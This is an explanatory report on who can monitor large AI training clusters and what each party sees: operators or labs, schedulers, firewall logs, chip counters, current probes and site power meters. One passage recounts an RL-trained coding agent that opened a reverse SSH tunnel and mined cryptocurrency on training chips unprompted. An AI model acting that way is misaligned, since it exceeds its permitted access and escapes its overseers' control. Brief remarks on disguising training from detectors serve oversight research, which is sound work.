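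On a cluster the lab manages, Aegis needs the lab's cooperation, as Meta's tool for finding failed servers does, because the lab would have to install the operator's library. A lab that writes its own library or modifies Nvidia's would have to add the counts itself, and those counts would belong to the lab.

Even an installed library can miss traffic, because AI chips can now start network transfers without involving the server's main processor, and some recent communication libraries use this to save time. Baydamirli and Unat (2026) point out in *SigmaTrace* that tools that monitor the main processor, such as Aegis, can't record these transfers. Their own tool can, but on a lab-managed cluster the lab would have to load it on the server along with the training program. The transfers still cross the operator's switches, so flow records like those LLMPrism uses would include them.

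A company with full access to the machines can observe much more. *EROICA* (2026) describes a system that profiles which functions the training software is running, across clusters of about 100,000 chips. It has been in service for a year and a half and correctly diagnosed 97.5% of the problems. An operator that runs the host software could use a similar system, but a bare-metal operator would have to ask the lab for the results.

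### The link to the internet

Data sets, users' requests and software updates reach the cluster over the general network. A firewall between that network and the internet allows or blocks connections according to a list of rules.

On a lab-managed cluster, the lab can set firewall rules on its own servers because it runs their operating systems. The operator protects its own equipment and may offer the lab a managed firewall, which the operator runs using rules the lab typically writes. If the operator's software runs on each server's main network card, as in Nvidia's NICo, the operator can in principle also block or record traffic there, and no program on the server can interfere. A lab that owns its cluster can install its own firewall and buy its own connection. The telecoms company then has better traffic records than the operator of the building.

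A firewall log records the time of each connection, the addresses at both ends and often the amount of data, even when the contents are encrypted. If a lab copied a trillion-parameter model out of the cluster at two bytes per parameter, the log would show about two terabytes going to one address. A backup of the same size would look the same. The log would contain very little about training, because the data the chips exchange never passes through the firewall.

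Firewall logs are more useful when software on the cluster does something nobody asked it to do. *Let It Flow* (2025), by an Alibaba-affiliated team, describes such a case during the training of ROME, an AI agent that writes and runs code. The team was using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for good results. Alibaba Cloud's managed firewall reported a burst of rule violations from the training servers. Some were attempts to reach machines on the internal network, and some of the traffic resembled cryptocurrency mining.

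The team first suspected an intruder or a mistake in its rules for outgoing traffic. But the violations recurred at irregular times in several training runs. The team then compared the times of the firewall's alerts with its training logs. The suspicious traffic always coincided with episodes in which the agent was running code, and the model's logs contained the commands that had started the traffic. In the most serious case, the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel, a connection from inside the cluster that lets someone outside send commands back in. Firewalls that only filter incoming connections don't stop this. The agent had also used some of the training chips to mine cryptocurrency. According to the team, none of the agent's instructions had asked for the tunnel or the mining.

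The firewall's records showed that something was wrong and on which servers, but only the lab's logs could show whether the cause was an agent or an intruder. If the team had looked only at its training curves, it might have noticed the problem much later or not at all.

The team's account of its own system gives no date for the incident and no count of the alerts, and only the team could examine the logs behind its explanation that the behaviour emerged from training. The order of events is more credible than the explanation, because the team had little to gain from admitting that an outside service noticed before it did. The account may also make cooperation look easier than it usually is. A lab that rents from an unrelated company might not receive such alerts unless it had paid for the service, and the operator might have no right to inspect the traffic closely enough to raise them.

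Investigating a similar incident would require the firewall's log and the lab's training log for the same hours, recorded by clocks that agree. Getting clocks to agree can be difficult. When a faulty part briefly cut four links during a 50,000-chip training run, Araujo and colleagues found that the network cards and the switches had recorded slightly different times for the failure.

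## Job schedulers and training code

An operator with good flow records can often work out which servers are running the same job. The company that runs the job scheduler already knows, because the scheduler picked the servers. The scheduler's log also shows who submitted the job, the exact command and how the job ended, none of which switches or power meters record.

### What a scheduler records

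The scheduler Slurm can keep more than 100 fields of information on each job, according to SchedMD's *sacct*, a manual from the company that develops it. An outsider would mostly want these:

| Field | What it holds | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Job name | Text that the user chose | It can be vague or misleading |
| User and account | Who submitted the job, and for which team or budget | Several people may share an account |
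| Submit, start and end times | When the job joined the queue, began and stopped | A restart resets the submit time |
| Node list | The servers the job held | The job may have left some of them idle |
| State and exit code | Whether the job completed, failed, ran out of time or lost a server | "Completed" means the program ended normally, not that the model was any good |
| Submit line | The full command that started the job | It can include training settings |
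| Batch script and environment | The script itself and the settings around it | Slurm stores these only if an administrator turns the option on |

A log like this gives the chip-hours of each job directly. If a job held 128 servers with eight chips each for 30 days, it used 1,024 chips for 720 hours, or 737,280 chip-hours.

But Slurm's standard listing can leave out part of a job's usage. When Slurm restarts a job after a failure, it writes a new record under the same job number, and the listing includes only the latest record unless somebody asks for duplicates. If the job above restarted at the end of day 20, the standard listing would give 245,760 chip-hours, a third of the real total. If the lab resubmits the job by hand instead, each attempt gets its own number, and the auditor has to connect them by job name or user.

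Whoever configures Slurm also decides whether it keeps job records. SchedMD's *Accounting and Resource Limits* describes a setting, "nojobs", that stops Slurm from storing them, and another that deletes them after a chosen time, such as 12 months. The administrator can choose whether to archive old records before deleting them. Slurm can also lose records by accident if the database is down long enough for its queue of unsaved records to fill up.

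The log can be incomplete even when nobody has changed these settings. If a lab reserves 1,000 servers in one long job and uses its own tools to start many programs inside it, Slurm lists only one job. On clusters that also run Kubernetes, a container service, people can bypass Slurm. CoreWeave warns its customers that Slurm doesn't account for programs placed by the standard Kubernetes scheduler, so an auditor needs the Kubernetes records too.

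The scheduler's log is the best single record of how a lab used a cluster. It links the servers and hours used to a person and a stated purpose, so nobody has to infer these from patterns of activity.

### One training job, from submission to checkpoint

Either CoreWeave or the lab can run SUNK (Slurm on Kubernetes), CoreWeave's version of Slurm. In SUNK Self-Service, CoreWeave installs and operates the scheduler and its database, which makes the cluster operator-managed. In SUNK Standard, the lab installs and operates them itself. Researchers submit jobs the same way in both modes.

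Suppose a researcher wants to train a model on those 128 servers.

1. The researcher packs the training code into a container and copies the data to the cluster's storage.
2. The researcher logs in and submits a short script, which asks for 128 servers and names the program to run. Slurm gives the job a number.
3. The job waits until enough servers are free. Slurm decides which waiting job goes first.
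4. Slurm assigns the servers and starts the program on all of them.
5. The program loads the model and the data, and training begins.
6. At regular intervals, the program saves a checkpoint, a copy of the model's parameters and the other values it needs to continue. If a server fails, the job can resume from the last checkpoint.

The lab can see all of this in either arrangement. The operator's view is very different in the two cases:

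| Step | Operator that runs the scheduler | Bare-metal operator, with the lab running the scheduler |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prepare | Amount of data in storage | The same, if it supplies the storage |
| 2. Submit | User, job name, command, number of servers | Nothing |
| 3. Wait | How long the job waits, and behind which others | Nothing |
| 4. Start | Exact time and list of servers | Power rising; which servers start to exchange data |
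| 5. Train | How busy each chip is, sorted by job | Power, temperature and traffic |
| 6. Checkpoint | Bursts of writing, next to the job that caused them | Bursts of writing, if it supplies the storage |
| Failure | The failed server and the job it stopped | The failed server, from its own checks or the lab's ticket |

The monitoring pages that come with SUNK are an example of the middle column. CoreWeave's *Slurm Cluster* describes a table of running jobs that lists each job's name, user, number of servers and chip use. The storage graph on that page typically has a large spike when a job starts and the program reads in the model and data, then smaller spikes at regular intervals as the program writes checkpoints.

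The operator can estimate a model's size from the size of those checkpoints without opening them, but it has to guess how many bytes the lab stores per parameter. If the lab stores 12 bytes (four for the parameter and eight for two running averages that many training methods use), a 6-terabyte checkpoint holds about 500 billion parameters. At 6 bytes per parameter, the same checkpoint would hold about a trillion.

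A second page estimates the computing rate of a single job. According to CoreWeave's *Slurm Job Metrics*, it multiplies an assumed speed for each chip (1,979 trillion operations a second for an H100) by the share of time the chip's arithmetic units are busy. For 1,024 H100s at 60%, the estimate would be about 1.2 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. CoreWeave warns that the figure is idealised and a poor guide to what the model computes. The estimate also assumes 8-bit training, which not every lab uses.

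If the customer turns on a feature for finding slow chips, the same page shows how fast the chips in groups of each size exchange data. Those group sizes follow from how the lab has divided its model among the chips, which is the kind of detail that a contract like OpenAI's is meant to keep from the operator.

An operator that runs the scheduler may not be free to read its log. These CoreWeave pages, written for customers, don't specify whether its own staff look at the same graphs. In Self-Service mode, the database of job records runs inside the customer's own Kubernetes cluster, although CoreWeave maintains it. CoreWeave states that it accesses customer data only as needed for critical operations. If job records count as customer data, CoreWeave's engineers could read them to repair the scheduler but not to answer a regulator's questionnaire.

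### Products between the two arrangements

Many clusters don't fit either column of the table exactly. In SUNK Standard, the lab runs Slurm. If it does so on CoreWeave's Kubernetes service, CoreWeave still supplies the operating system image and drivers and runs Kubernetes, so it can see the containers in which Slurm runs and any programs the lab starts outside Slurm.

The lab keeps control of the job records. SUNK turns on job accounting by default and stores the records in a local database, but CoreWeave's *How do I set up Slurm accounting for priority scheduling?* explains how to send them to a remote database instead, which could be outside CoreWeave's facilities. An auditor should also ask whether the lab's copy of SUNK sends job data to CoreWeave's monitoring service, because the operator might then have a partial copy of the lab's records.

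Amazon divides the work differently in SageMaker HyperPod, its service for large training clusters. Users log in to the cluster's machines, including the one that runs Slurm, and schedule their own jobs (AWS's *Orchestrating SageMaker HyperPod clusters with Slurm*). But an AWS program writes part of Slurm's configuration, including the names of the servers and partitions, which are groups of servers with their own queues. The program overwrites changes to that part, and AWS strongly advises customers against making any (AWS's *What particular configurations HyperPod manages in Slurm configuration files*).

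A setting determines what happens when a customer edits the Slurm configuration. By default, AWS controls which servers belong to which partition. If the customer has changed these assignments by hand, AWS pauses updates to the cluster until someone resolves the difference, according to AWS's *Amazon SageMaker HyperPod now supports API-driven Slurm configuration* (2026). The customer can accept AWS's version, keep its own changes or edit the file so that the two agree.

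When a HyperPod cluster has several controller machines, its job records go to a database service that AWS hosts (AWS). Customers can also set up monitoring that exports the number and state of their jobs to a second hosted service (AWS's *Exported metrics reference*). AWS controls some of the scheduler's settings and stores its job records, but this doesn't show that AWS's employees may read the records.

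Crusoe's managed Slurm service divides control in a similar way. Its software reverts any change a customer makes to the core Slurm components, but the customer controls the list of users (Crusoe's *Advanced*). So when an operator tells a regulator that it "manages" the scheduler, the regulator should ask who has an administrator's account on the job database and whether anyone at the operator has used it.

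### Which arrangement real labs use

Product and partner names are rarely enough to tell who runs the scheduler on a real cluster. The table sorts some of the clusters from earlier sections, and a 2026 deal between Anthropic and CoreWeave, by the best evidence on each.

| Cluster | Arrangement | Evidence | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI at CoreWeave | Lab-managed | The May 2025 contract covers bare metal and makes whatever OpenAI installs part of its own environment | Which of the two known contracts covers a given order |
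| OpenAI at Abilene | Probably lab-managed | Epoch AI treats Oracle as the owner of the chips; OpenAI helped design the network method in use there | The private contract with Oracle |
| OpenAI at Microsoft's Fairwater | Unclear, perhaps lab-managed | The same network method runs there, but Microsoft helped design it too | Who administers the hosts and the scheduler |
| OpenAI in Milam County (planned) | Perhaps lab-owned | SB Energy builds and runs the campus; OpenAI controls the design of the racks and the cluster | Who buys or leases the machines |
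| Anthropic at CoreWeave | Unclear | Bloomberg's report of the deal | Whether Anthropic rents plain machines or a managed scheduler |
| Meta at CoreWeave | Operator-managed or lab-managed | The contract allows both | The confidential order forms |
| Meta's own 150-megawatt site | None of the three | Meta is both lab and operator | Already settled |

The evidence that the lab controls the scheduler is strongest for OpenAI at CoreWeave, because the contract is public. At Abilene, the lab's control is an inference. A lab that chooses the routes its data takes through the network has to control the software on the servers, and it would be odd for that lab to hand over the scheduler. But Oracle could still operate the machines that the scheduler runs on.

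A deal announcement can leave unclear which product an AI lab is buying. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Will Use CoreWeave’s AI Capacity to Power Claude* (2026) reports a multiyear, multibillion-dollar contract for several types of Nvidia chip in US data centres, which Anthropic will use to build and run its Claude models. That description would fit bare metal, SUNK Standard or SUNK Self-Service, all of which CoreWeave sells.

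Anthropic also uses capacity from Amazon, Google and the cloud company Fluidstack, and the arrangement could differ with each. A provider's catalogue is weak evidence of the arrangement, because AWS selling HyperPod to any customer doesn't show that Anthropic uses it. A published contract, or an engineering paper that identifies who administers the scheduler, would be much stronger evidence.

A cluster that runs SUNK, CoreWeave's scheduler, may have an operator other than CoreWeave, or no outside operator. CoreWeave lets customers run SUNK outside its own cloud, and SemiAnalysis' *ClusterMAX 2.0*, a review of AI cloud companies, reports that some have bought licences to do so.

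Meta's own site is the simplest case because one company holds the scheduler's log, the power readings and the training code. Its engineers can compare all three without asking anyone, but an auditor has no second company that could contradict them.

### What stays with the lab

The lab almost always controls the training code, data, training settings, model weights and test results, even when the operator runs all the underlying infrastructure. CoreWeave's *Shared Responsibility Model* makes customers solely responsible for their data and the programs in their containers. The operator could often access these files because many are stored on its disks, but it doesn't write or choose them.

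*Training code* arrives in a container, which a managed operator can start without looking inside.

*Training data* passes through the operator's storage and switches. The operator can measure how much of it a job reads, but only someone who opens the files can see whether it consists of web pages, videos or protein sequences.

*Hyperparameters* are settings the lab chooses before training, such as how much to change the parameters at each step. They are the most likely to leak. If a researcher types them into the command that submits a job, the scheduler logs them, and many people also put them in the job's name to tell their experiments apart. A lab that wants to keep its settings from a managed operator should store them in a file inside the container.

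Model weights may be stored as checkpoints on the operator's disks. The operator can then see their size and dates, but can't use them if the lab has encrypted them.

*Evaluation results* are scores on tests of what the model can do, including tests for dangerous abilities. A scheduler might list a job with "eval" in its name that ended normally after three hours, but the score would be in a file that belongs to the lab. A regulator would therefore find almost nothing in an operator's records about what a model can do.

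### When the lab asks for help

Labs do let operators see more when something breaks. Alibaba Cloud's engineers had a strong reason to want this, because ordinary monitoring could explain only 29.6% of the slowdowns they studied over nine months, according to *EROICA*. Software, such as customers' code and settings, caused 48.2% of the slowdowns, and hardware caused 44.4%. For most of the cases that monitoring couldn't explain, the engineers had to reproduce the problem on a separate test system, which took days to months. They often didn't have the customer's code and used similar open-source models instead.

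EROICA, their diagnostic system, is loaded by adding one line to the customer's program. It then times two functions that every ordinary training step uses, one that fetches data and one that updates the parameters. If recent steps become more than 5% slower than the fastest recent one, or if the program stops for five times the length of a normal step, EROICA records everything the program does on every chip for 20 seconds.

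The recording is about 3 gigabytes per chip, which is far too much to collect from thousands of chips, so the tool reduces it locally to a summary of about 30 kilobytes. For each function, the summary holds the share of time that the function delayed training, how heavily it used the hardware, and how steady that use was. A central program then compares the chips. If one chip's summary differs from the others, the fault is probably there, and if all of them spend too long on the same function, the cause is probably the code or the configuration.

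In one case, a customer's job training a robotics model on 128 chips froze, and the customer asked Alibaba for a diagnosis. EROICA found that one chip's program was stuck in a function that loads data in advance, while the others were waiting for it. Alibaba's engineers told the customer to paste that finding and the relevant code into Cursor, an AI coding tool, which identified the bug. A debugging line that printed a value needed data from all the chips, but not every chip had reached that line, so the job kept waiting. Cursor rewrote the code and the job resumed.

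Alibaba solved the problem without receiving the customer's code, but the summaries it saw include the names of functions and the chain of calls that led to them. In this case, the function was in a file with "robot_dataset" in its name. An operator with only power readings couldn't have known that this was a robotics model. The customer did give its code to Cursor, so the operator is not the only company that could leak a lab's secrets.

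Alibaba learned more from other cases. One customer was training a video model on 3,400 chips, and each step took 10.5 seconds instead of the expected 8.5. EROICA found four causes, including a dead network card and a few overloaded data-loading programs. The busiest chip also spent 46% more time computing than the least busy one. When Alibaba asked about this, the customer confirmed that its videos varied in length, so some chips had more work than others. After the repairs, the job processed 9,644 samples a day, up from 7,173.

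By the end, Alibaba knew what kind of model this was, how many chips it used, how long each step took and how much data it consumed per day. On a bare-metal cluster, the operator would normally know only the number of chips. An auditor could therefore learn a lot from an operator's support records, but the lab's consent to a repair probably doesn't cover sharing what the operator learned from it. The records also cover only the jobs that went wrong.

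In *TSGuard*, Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026) took the opposite approach and gave customers the operator's knowledge. They studied about 1,300 incidents on Microsoft Azure's AI clusters between April 2023 and March 2024. Customers couldn't control the hardware, and Microsoft's engineers couldn't see the settings of the customers' jobs. Half the incidents took more than 52.5 hours to resolve, partly because customers described the same fault in many ways and the engineers had to ask for more details.

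TSGuard is a group of AI agents that run on the customer's side. Yang and colleagues first had it build a library of past incidents, their causes and the rules that Microsoft's engineers follow. When a job fails, the agents propose a cause, test it, and propose another if the test doesn't support it. If they can't find the cause, they send Microsoft a report of what they have ruled out.

One incident shows why the operator's knowledge is needed. A customer's program reported that it couldn't open a network device, and a general-purpose AI model wrongly blamed broken hardware. Microsoft's engineers knew that the device was the server's ordinary network card, which the customer had mistakenly listed among the fast cards for communication between chips. Finding the cause required both the customer's setting and Microsoft's knowledge of what it should be.

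In a test on Azure's past incidents, TSGuard scored 0.854 out of 1 on a standard measure of accuracy, 19.8% better than the best earlier system. If labs adopt tools like this, operators will receive fewer tickets, and most of those will concern faults in their own equipment. Microsoft would spend less time on customers' mistakes but also learn less about their jobs.

### Why each side wants its arrangement

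Labs want to run their own schedulers partly for secrecy. A job list reveals a lab's research plans, including which experiments it tried, how many chips it gave to each and which ones it stopped early. According to SemiAnalysis, leading labs keep a huge backlog of small, low-priority experiments, such as tests of new learning rates or data mixtures, to fill servers that would otherwise sit idle. The job list would be very useful to a competitor, and the operator may be renting machines to several competitors at once.

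The other reason is control over performance. A lab wants to choose which machines a job gets, when to exclude a suspect machine and which driver version to run. Operators can offer some of this control within a managed service. CoreWeave, for example, lets customers choose when to install a new driver, but moves them to a supported version once the old one reaches end of life. A lab in the middle of a long run might not want anyone else to decide when to change drivers.

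Operators also limit their liability by staying out of customers' job schedulers and training code. If a customer loses its data or trains something illegal, an operator that only supplied working machines can point to the division of responsibility in its terms. An operator that could read the job names might have to explain why it ignored a suspicious one. Supplying bare metal also spares the operator much of the work of helping customers with their own bugs.

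But bare metal is easy for rivals to copy, and companies that sell a managed scheduler can charge for more than chips. CoreWeave argues that the difficult part for most research teams is now everything after getting chips, including scheduling, user access and monitoring, and that teams "shouldn't have to" build these themselves. This is a sales pitch, but the incident data from Azure and Alibaba support the claim that customers struggle. SemiAnalysis doubts that licences for SUNK bring in much money, so the software probably matters more to CoreWeave for attracting customers to rent its machines.

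Small companies without cluster engineers will probably use the operator's managed scheduler, since they gain a lot from it and have less to hide. A leading lab has the staff to run its own scheduler and the most to lose from sharing the log. Operators are therefore likely to have their best records on small customers and their worst on the labs that train the largest models.

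## Telling training from other work

Flow records can show that thousands of chips are working on one job, but the method for reading them assumes that the job is training. Bills and inventories don't show whether it is training either. An operator without a scheduler log can still measure the machines it runs. Three studies published in 2026 tested whether physical measurements can distinguish training from other work, using counters on the chips, a sensor on one chip's power cable, and the simulated power draw of a whole site.

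### One training step, measured from outside

In each training step, a forward pass produces the model's output, a backward pass calculates how much each parameter contributed to the error, and an optimiser update changes the parameters. Inference needs only the forward pass. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari put the backward pass at about twice the computation of the forward pass, so training on a text takes about three times as much computation as running the forward pass alone.

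In a large job, the chips also stop computing in every step to exchange results. *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (Ko and Zhu, 2025) uses published measurements to model the resulting power swings. In the model, a job completes 0.5 to 1.5 steps a second. The chips compute for 55–80% of each step and draw about 30% less power while communicating.

Suppose a job takes one step a second, computing for 0.7 seconds at 10 megawatts and communicating for 0.3 seconds at 7 megawatts. A fast meter would show the load drop and recover 300 times over five minutes, but the average for that period would be 9.1 megawatts. In practice the load could fall much further, to 2 megawatts if the drop matched the 80% that *EasyRider* gives for an H100.

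Inference draws power in a less regular pattern than training, because users' requests are independent of one another and a rise on some chips tends to coincide with a fall on others. A site that serves many users can draw as much power as one that trains a model, but its total load usually doesn't rise and fall in a single regular cycle.

### Counters on the chip

Nvidia's chips continuously take measurements that software on the server can read. Rahman and Tajdari read nine of them once a second: how busy the chip is, how busy its memory is, how much memory is in use, power draw, temperature, two clock speeds, and traffic in each direction between the chip and the rest of the server. None of these contains code, training data or model weights.

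The 1,404 recorded runs covered nine types of Nvidia chip, from a laptop chip to the B200 data-centre chip. Of these runs, 867 were training, 352 were inference, and 185 were other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The largest training jobs used models with 70 billion parameters.

Their classifier usually looks at 30 seconds of readings at a time:

1. It turns the nine series into 166 statistics, such as averages, spreads and the strength of any repeating pattern.
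2. A random forest, which is a large set of decision trees that vote, decides whether the work is AI at all.
3. If it is, another random forest chooses between training and inference. This one ignores the absolute levels of power and memory use and relies on how the readings change over time.

Identifying training by its levels of calculation and memory traffic alone would cause many mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training cases, chosen to be hard to tell from training, on one chip model, and 101 of them had the same balance of calculation and memory traffic as training.

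The classifier labelled 98.2% of the 30-second windows correctly. It caught 98.9% of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training (its false-positive rate). Rahman and Tajdari also trained it on all but one chip model and tested it on that one, repeating this for each model, and accuracy stayed above 99%. They checked the chip's power readings against a smart plug's on a desktop computer. In ordinary workloads, each extra watt on the chip's counter corresponded to about 0.97 extra watts at the wall.

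All the tests ran on single servers with at most eight chips, and none included a service that answers many users at once. That is a serious gap, because such services are the main use of a lab's cluster other than training. The 3.06% figure may therefore be a poor guide to how often the classifier would mistake a real chatbot service for training.

### A clamp on the power cable

In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) put a current probe, a coil that senses the magnetic field of a changing current, around the supply cable of one Nvidia H200. They used no software on the server. The probe took about 10 million readings a second, and each recording lasted five seconds.

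The 930 recordings cover 17 openly available language models of 4 to 21 billion parameters, each running inference and three kinds of training, plus 25 non-AI workloads, including an idle chip. Training makes up 510 of the recordings, so labeling every recording as training would be right 54.8% of the time. The paper's classifier was right 97% of the time on language models that were not in its training data.

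The optimiser update is the clearest sign of training. During the forward and backward passes, the chip calculates intensively. During the update, it probably spends most of its time moving parameters to and from memory, so it draws less current and its power varies differently. This dip occurs even on a single chip, so it doesn't depend on chips waiting for each other.

The very fast sampling was mostly unnecessary, since accuracy was still 94.6% at about 38,000 readings a second. Even at that rate, with two bytes per reading, probes on 10,000 chips would produce about 66 terabytes a day, so an operator would have to classify the readings near the chip and discard most of them.

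Gargiulo and Kulp also recorded only prefill-style inference passes. Prefill is the stage in which a language model processes the user's whole prompt, before it generates the answer piece by piece in a stage called decode. Prefill is limited by how fast the chip calculates, and decode by how fast it can read its memory. The study covered only one chip, so it is unclear how well the classifier would work on others.

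### The power of a whole site

An outside inspector will rarely get close enough to the chips to use either method. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, therefore tested whether a meter on the building's supply could detect the regular rise and fall in power draw during training. Because companies keep recordings from real sites private, the researchers used simulated ones.

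In each simulation, one large job has 90% of the site's peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs share the rest. (Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model, usually for a particular purpose.) The large job is either training, based on Ko and Zhu's model, or inference. The detector has to tell which, from five minutes of readings:

1. It cuts the readings into 36 overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
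2. In each frame, it measures how strongly the power rises and falls at 23 frequencies between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles a second. Each frequency gets a contrast, the logarithm of its strength divided by the frame's median strength.
3. It looks for the best path through the frames, choosing one frequency in each. The path earns the contrast of every frequency it visits and loses one point for each place it moves up or down between frames.
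4. It divides the path's total by 36. A score above about 0.91 counts as training, because only 1% of the simulated inference sites score that high.

The path can bend because a real job's step rate drifts. One overheated chip or congested link can slow every step for hours. A simpler test that looked for one fixed frequency detected 98% of training runs with a perfectly steady step rate, but only 23% when the rate wandered by 0.4 steps a second. The path method detected all runs at that level of drift and 96% at the largest drift tested.

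The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average each over no more than half a second. For the 10-megawatt job, a meter that averages over one second would read 9.1 megawatts every time, because each reading would cover one full cycle. Half-second averages would range between 8.2 and 10 megawatts, so the beat would still be visible. In the simulations, one-second averaging cut detection to 32%.

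Perhaps few operators have meters fast enough for this test. At Meta's site, the panel sensors report every three seconds at best, and the rack readings are one-second averages. An operator with similar equipment couldn't apply the test to its old logs, and would have to install faster meters before the period it wanted to report on.

The simulated data are the main weakness. Ko and Zhu's training model broadly agrees with public power traces, but they had no site-wide measurements to test it against. They did not model inference, so Kimpson and colleagues wrote their own inference model, which they have not compared with real traces. The 1% false-alarm rate depends on that model, and real inference may be more regular than the simulated inference.

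Some work other than training also has a steady rhythm. Kimpson and colleagues give as examples servers that do only prefill, large batches of offline inference, and non-AI programs that repeat the same calculation. An A100 they measured also had a power-management loop of its own that cycled 0.31 to 0.45 times a second. A detector could classify any of these as training. An inspector could list each site's known rhythms and ignore them, but would need access to the equipment to make the list.

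The method can also miss ordinary training. It detects only synchronous training, in which the chips work through each step together, and only within its frequency range. Some jobs repeat their steps too slowly for it. *A Pre-Dispatch Resonance Safety Criterion for AI Training Clusters* (2026) cites measurements of large H100 jobs whose power swings repeated anywhere from once a second to once every tens of seconds. The 3,400-chip video model that Alibaba diagnosed took 10.5 seconds per step, or about 0.1 steps a second, which is a third of the detector's lowest frequency. The inspector could extend the range downwards but would need longer frames. Power smoothing between the chips and the meter can also flatten the swings, although a meter on the chips' side of the energy-storage equipment would still record them.

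### Who could take each measurement

The three methods need access to different parts of the cluster, so the arrangement between operator and lab decides who can use them.

| Measurement | Operator-managed | Lab-managed | Lab-owned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip counters, once a second | Operator | Lab; the operator may get some readings through the management controller | Lab |
| Current probe on each chip | Operator | Operator, if the contract allows it | Lab |
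| Site power, at least twice a second | Operator | Operator | Operator |

Rahman and Tajdari consider a cloud customer who controls its own programs but not the host's operating system, as in an operator-managed cluster. The operator of such a cluster runs the monitoring software, and common tools already collect data similar to the study's. One of these tools takes readings every 10 seconds by default, according to its documentation, Omnia's *DCGM Metrics*, so the operator would have to collect them ten times as often to match the study.

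On bare metal, the operator would usually have to ask the lab for the readings, and would then pass on the lab's account of its own work. Rahman and Tajdari also consider a company that controls all the software on its own machines, which is much the same position as a bare-metal lab's. For that case, they require chips that protect the counters from tampering, readings signed by the hardware, and a check that the monitoring program itself is genuine. They say the field still has to build the necessary hardware.

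A bare-metal operator can also get some of the readings from the management controller. But at NICo's rate of one reading a minute, a 30-second window would often contain none. Rahman and Tajdari did not test their classifier on data this sparse, so an operator can't assume their 98.2% result would hold.

A current probe needs no access to software, but someone must open the server to attach it. The operator's technicians do that kind of work on machines the operator supplies, but on a lab-owned cluster they would need the lab's permission. Gargiulo and Kulp expect that an inspector using probes would also need to monitor them on site continuously. The H200 they tested has its own power cable, whereas chips in the eight-chip servers common in large clusters generally draw power through the board they sit on, so a probe for those servers would need a different design.

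Only the site meter works in all three arrangements, and an auditor could install a separate one without touching the lab's machines. This makes it the easiest method to access, but the evidence for it is the weakest because it is the only one that has never been tested on a real load.

The operator may have access to data that its contract doesn't allow it to collect. Collecting fast power readings to find out whether the lab is training would very probably break the limit on statistics in OpenAI's contract with CoreWeave, and so would recording the classifier's outputs.

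### How often a flag would be right

An accuracy of 98.2% doesn't mean that 98.2% of the classifier's training flags are correct. That share also depends on how common training is among the work it checks. Suppose an operator classifies 1,000 runs, of which 100 are training, and the error rates from Rahman and Tajdari's study apply to each run:

- Of the 100 training runs, the classifier flags 98.9%, or about 99.
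- Of the 900 other runs, it wrongly flags 3.06%, or about 28.
- It raises about 127 flags in total, of which 99 are right, or about 78%.

The table repeats the calculation for other shares of training.

| Training runs among 1,000 | True flags | False flags | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 495 | 15 | 97% |
| 100 | 99 | 28 | 78% |
| 10 | 10 | 30 | 25% |

More than half of the runs in the study were training, which is why 97.4% of its flags were right. If an operator's customers mostly ran inference, a much smaller share of the same classifier's flags would be right. At a leading lab's cluster, most flags would be right because training is common, but they would only confirm that some training took place, which is already expected. Flags would be more informative on a cluster that a lab had declared to be for inference only, but training should be rare there, so a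 larger share of them would be false.

The example also simplifies the study, which scored 30-second windows rather than whole runs. A chip that does only inference for a day produces 2,880 windows, and at a false-positive rate of 3.06%, about 88 of them would be flagged as training. These errors probably aren't random. Accuracy barely changed between 5-second and 2-minute windows, which suggests that some kinds of work resemble training however long the window is. An operator therefore may not be able to avoid false alarms by ignoring scattered flags and acting only when most of a run's windows are flagged.

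In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later found a clear case of this by taking two classifiers that Gargiulo and Kulp had published and running them on new recordings from an H200. One flagged every window of prefill as training, and the other flagged only 2.4%. An operator that used the first on servers dedicated to prefill would report training on all of them every day, and averaging would not correct the error. Accuracy also falls, in some tests to below 50%, when a customer disguises its training.

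### Checking what the lab declared

Kimpson tried to avoid this problem. The lab declares what work a chip will do, an inspector records the chip's current as it runs, and software later raises an alarm when the current looks different. The inspector can build this detector without examples of training. The software uses an isolation forest, which measures how easily a few random cuts through the data separate a new window of current readings from the recorded ones. Unusual windows are easy to separate, so they get high scores.

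The test used 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200 running a small model of 168 million parameters. The declared work was decode, prefill and idling. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the training windows and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One false alarm is too few for a reliable rate, but if every chip in a cluster of 10,000 raised them at that rate, inspectors would face about 27,000 a day. They would need some way to combine the alarms from chips that do the same job.

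The result also depends on complete recordings. When Kimpson left prefill out of the recordings, the detector flagged all of it as undeclared. A detector based on about four minutes of decode from a single day flagged 29% of the decode from other days, which suggests that inspectors should spread the recording over several sessions. A lab that serves many models to many users would have to declare and record far more kinds of work than the three in this test, and Kimpson did not measure how the effort would grow.

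An alarm means only that the chip did something undeclared. Non-AI programs triggered the alarm almost constantly, and their scores fell in the same range as training's. If a contract or law required the lab to declare everything it ran, an alarm might be enough to justify questioning the lab. The operator of a lab-managed cluster couldn't run the check alone, because without the lab's declaration it wouldn't know what the chips were doing during the recordings.

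### What a flag leaves out

Even when these methods correctly flag training, they don't show how large the run was, what data it used or what the model was for. A chip fine-tuning a small customer-service model and a chip helping to train a lab's largest model both count as "training". The power method would also flag a site that is allowed to fine-tune models, and Kimpson and colleagues acknowledge that their detector can't identify which run a beat belongs to.

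Chip counters and current probes classify each chip separately, so they don't show which chips belong to the same run. Flow records can show that, along with how many chips the run used and how long it lasted. The site meter measures everything behind it together, so it can't identify individual chips.

Power readings also can't establish the size of a run. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) calculated from measurements on A100 chips that a power record alone puts only a weak limit on how much undeclared computing could have taken place, because the energy used per operation varies so much with the type of calculation.

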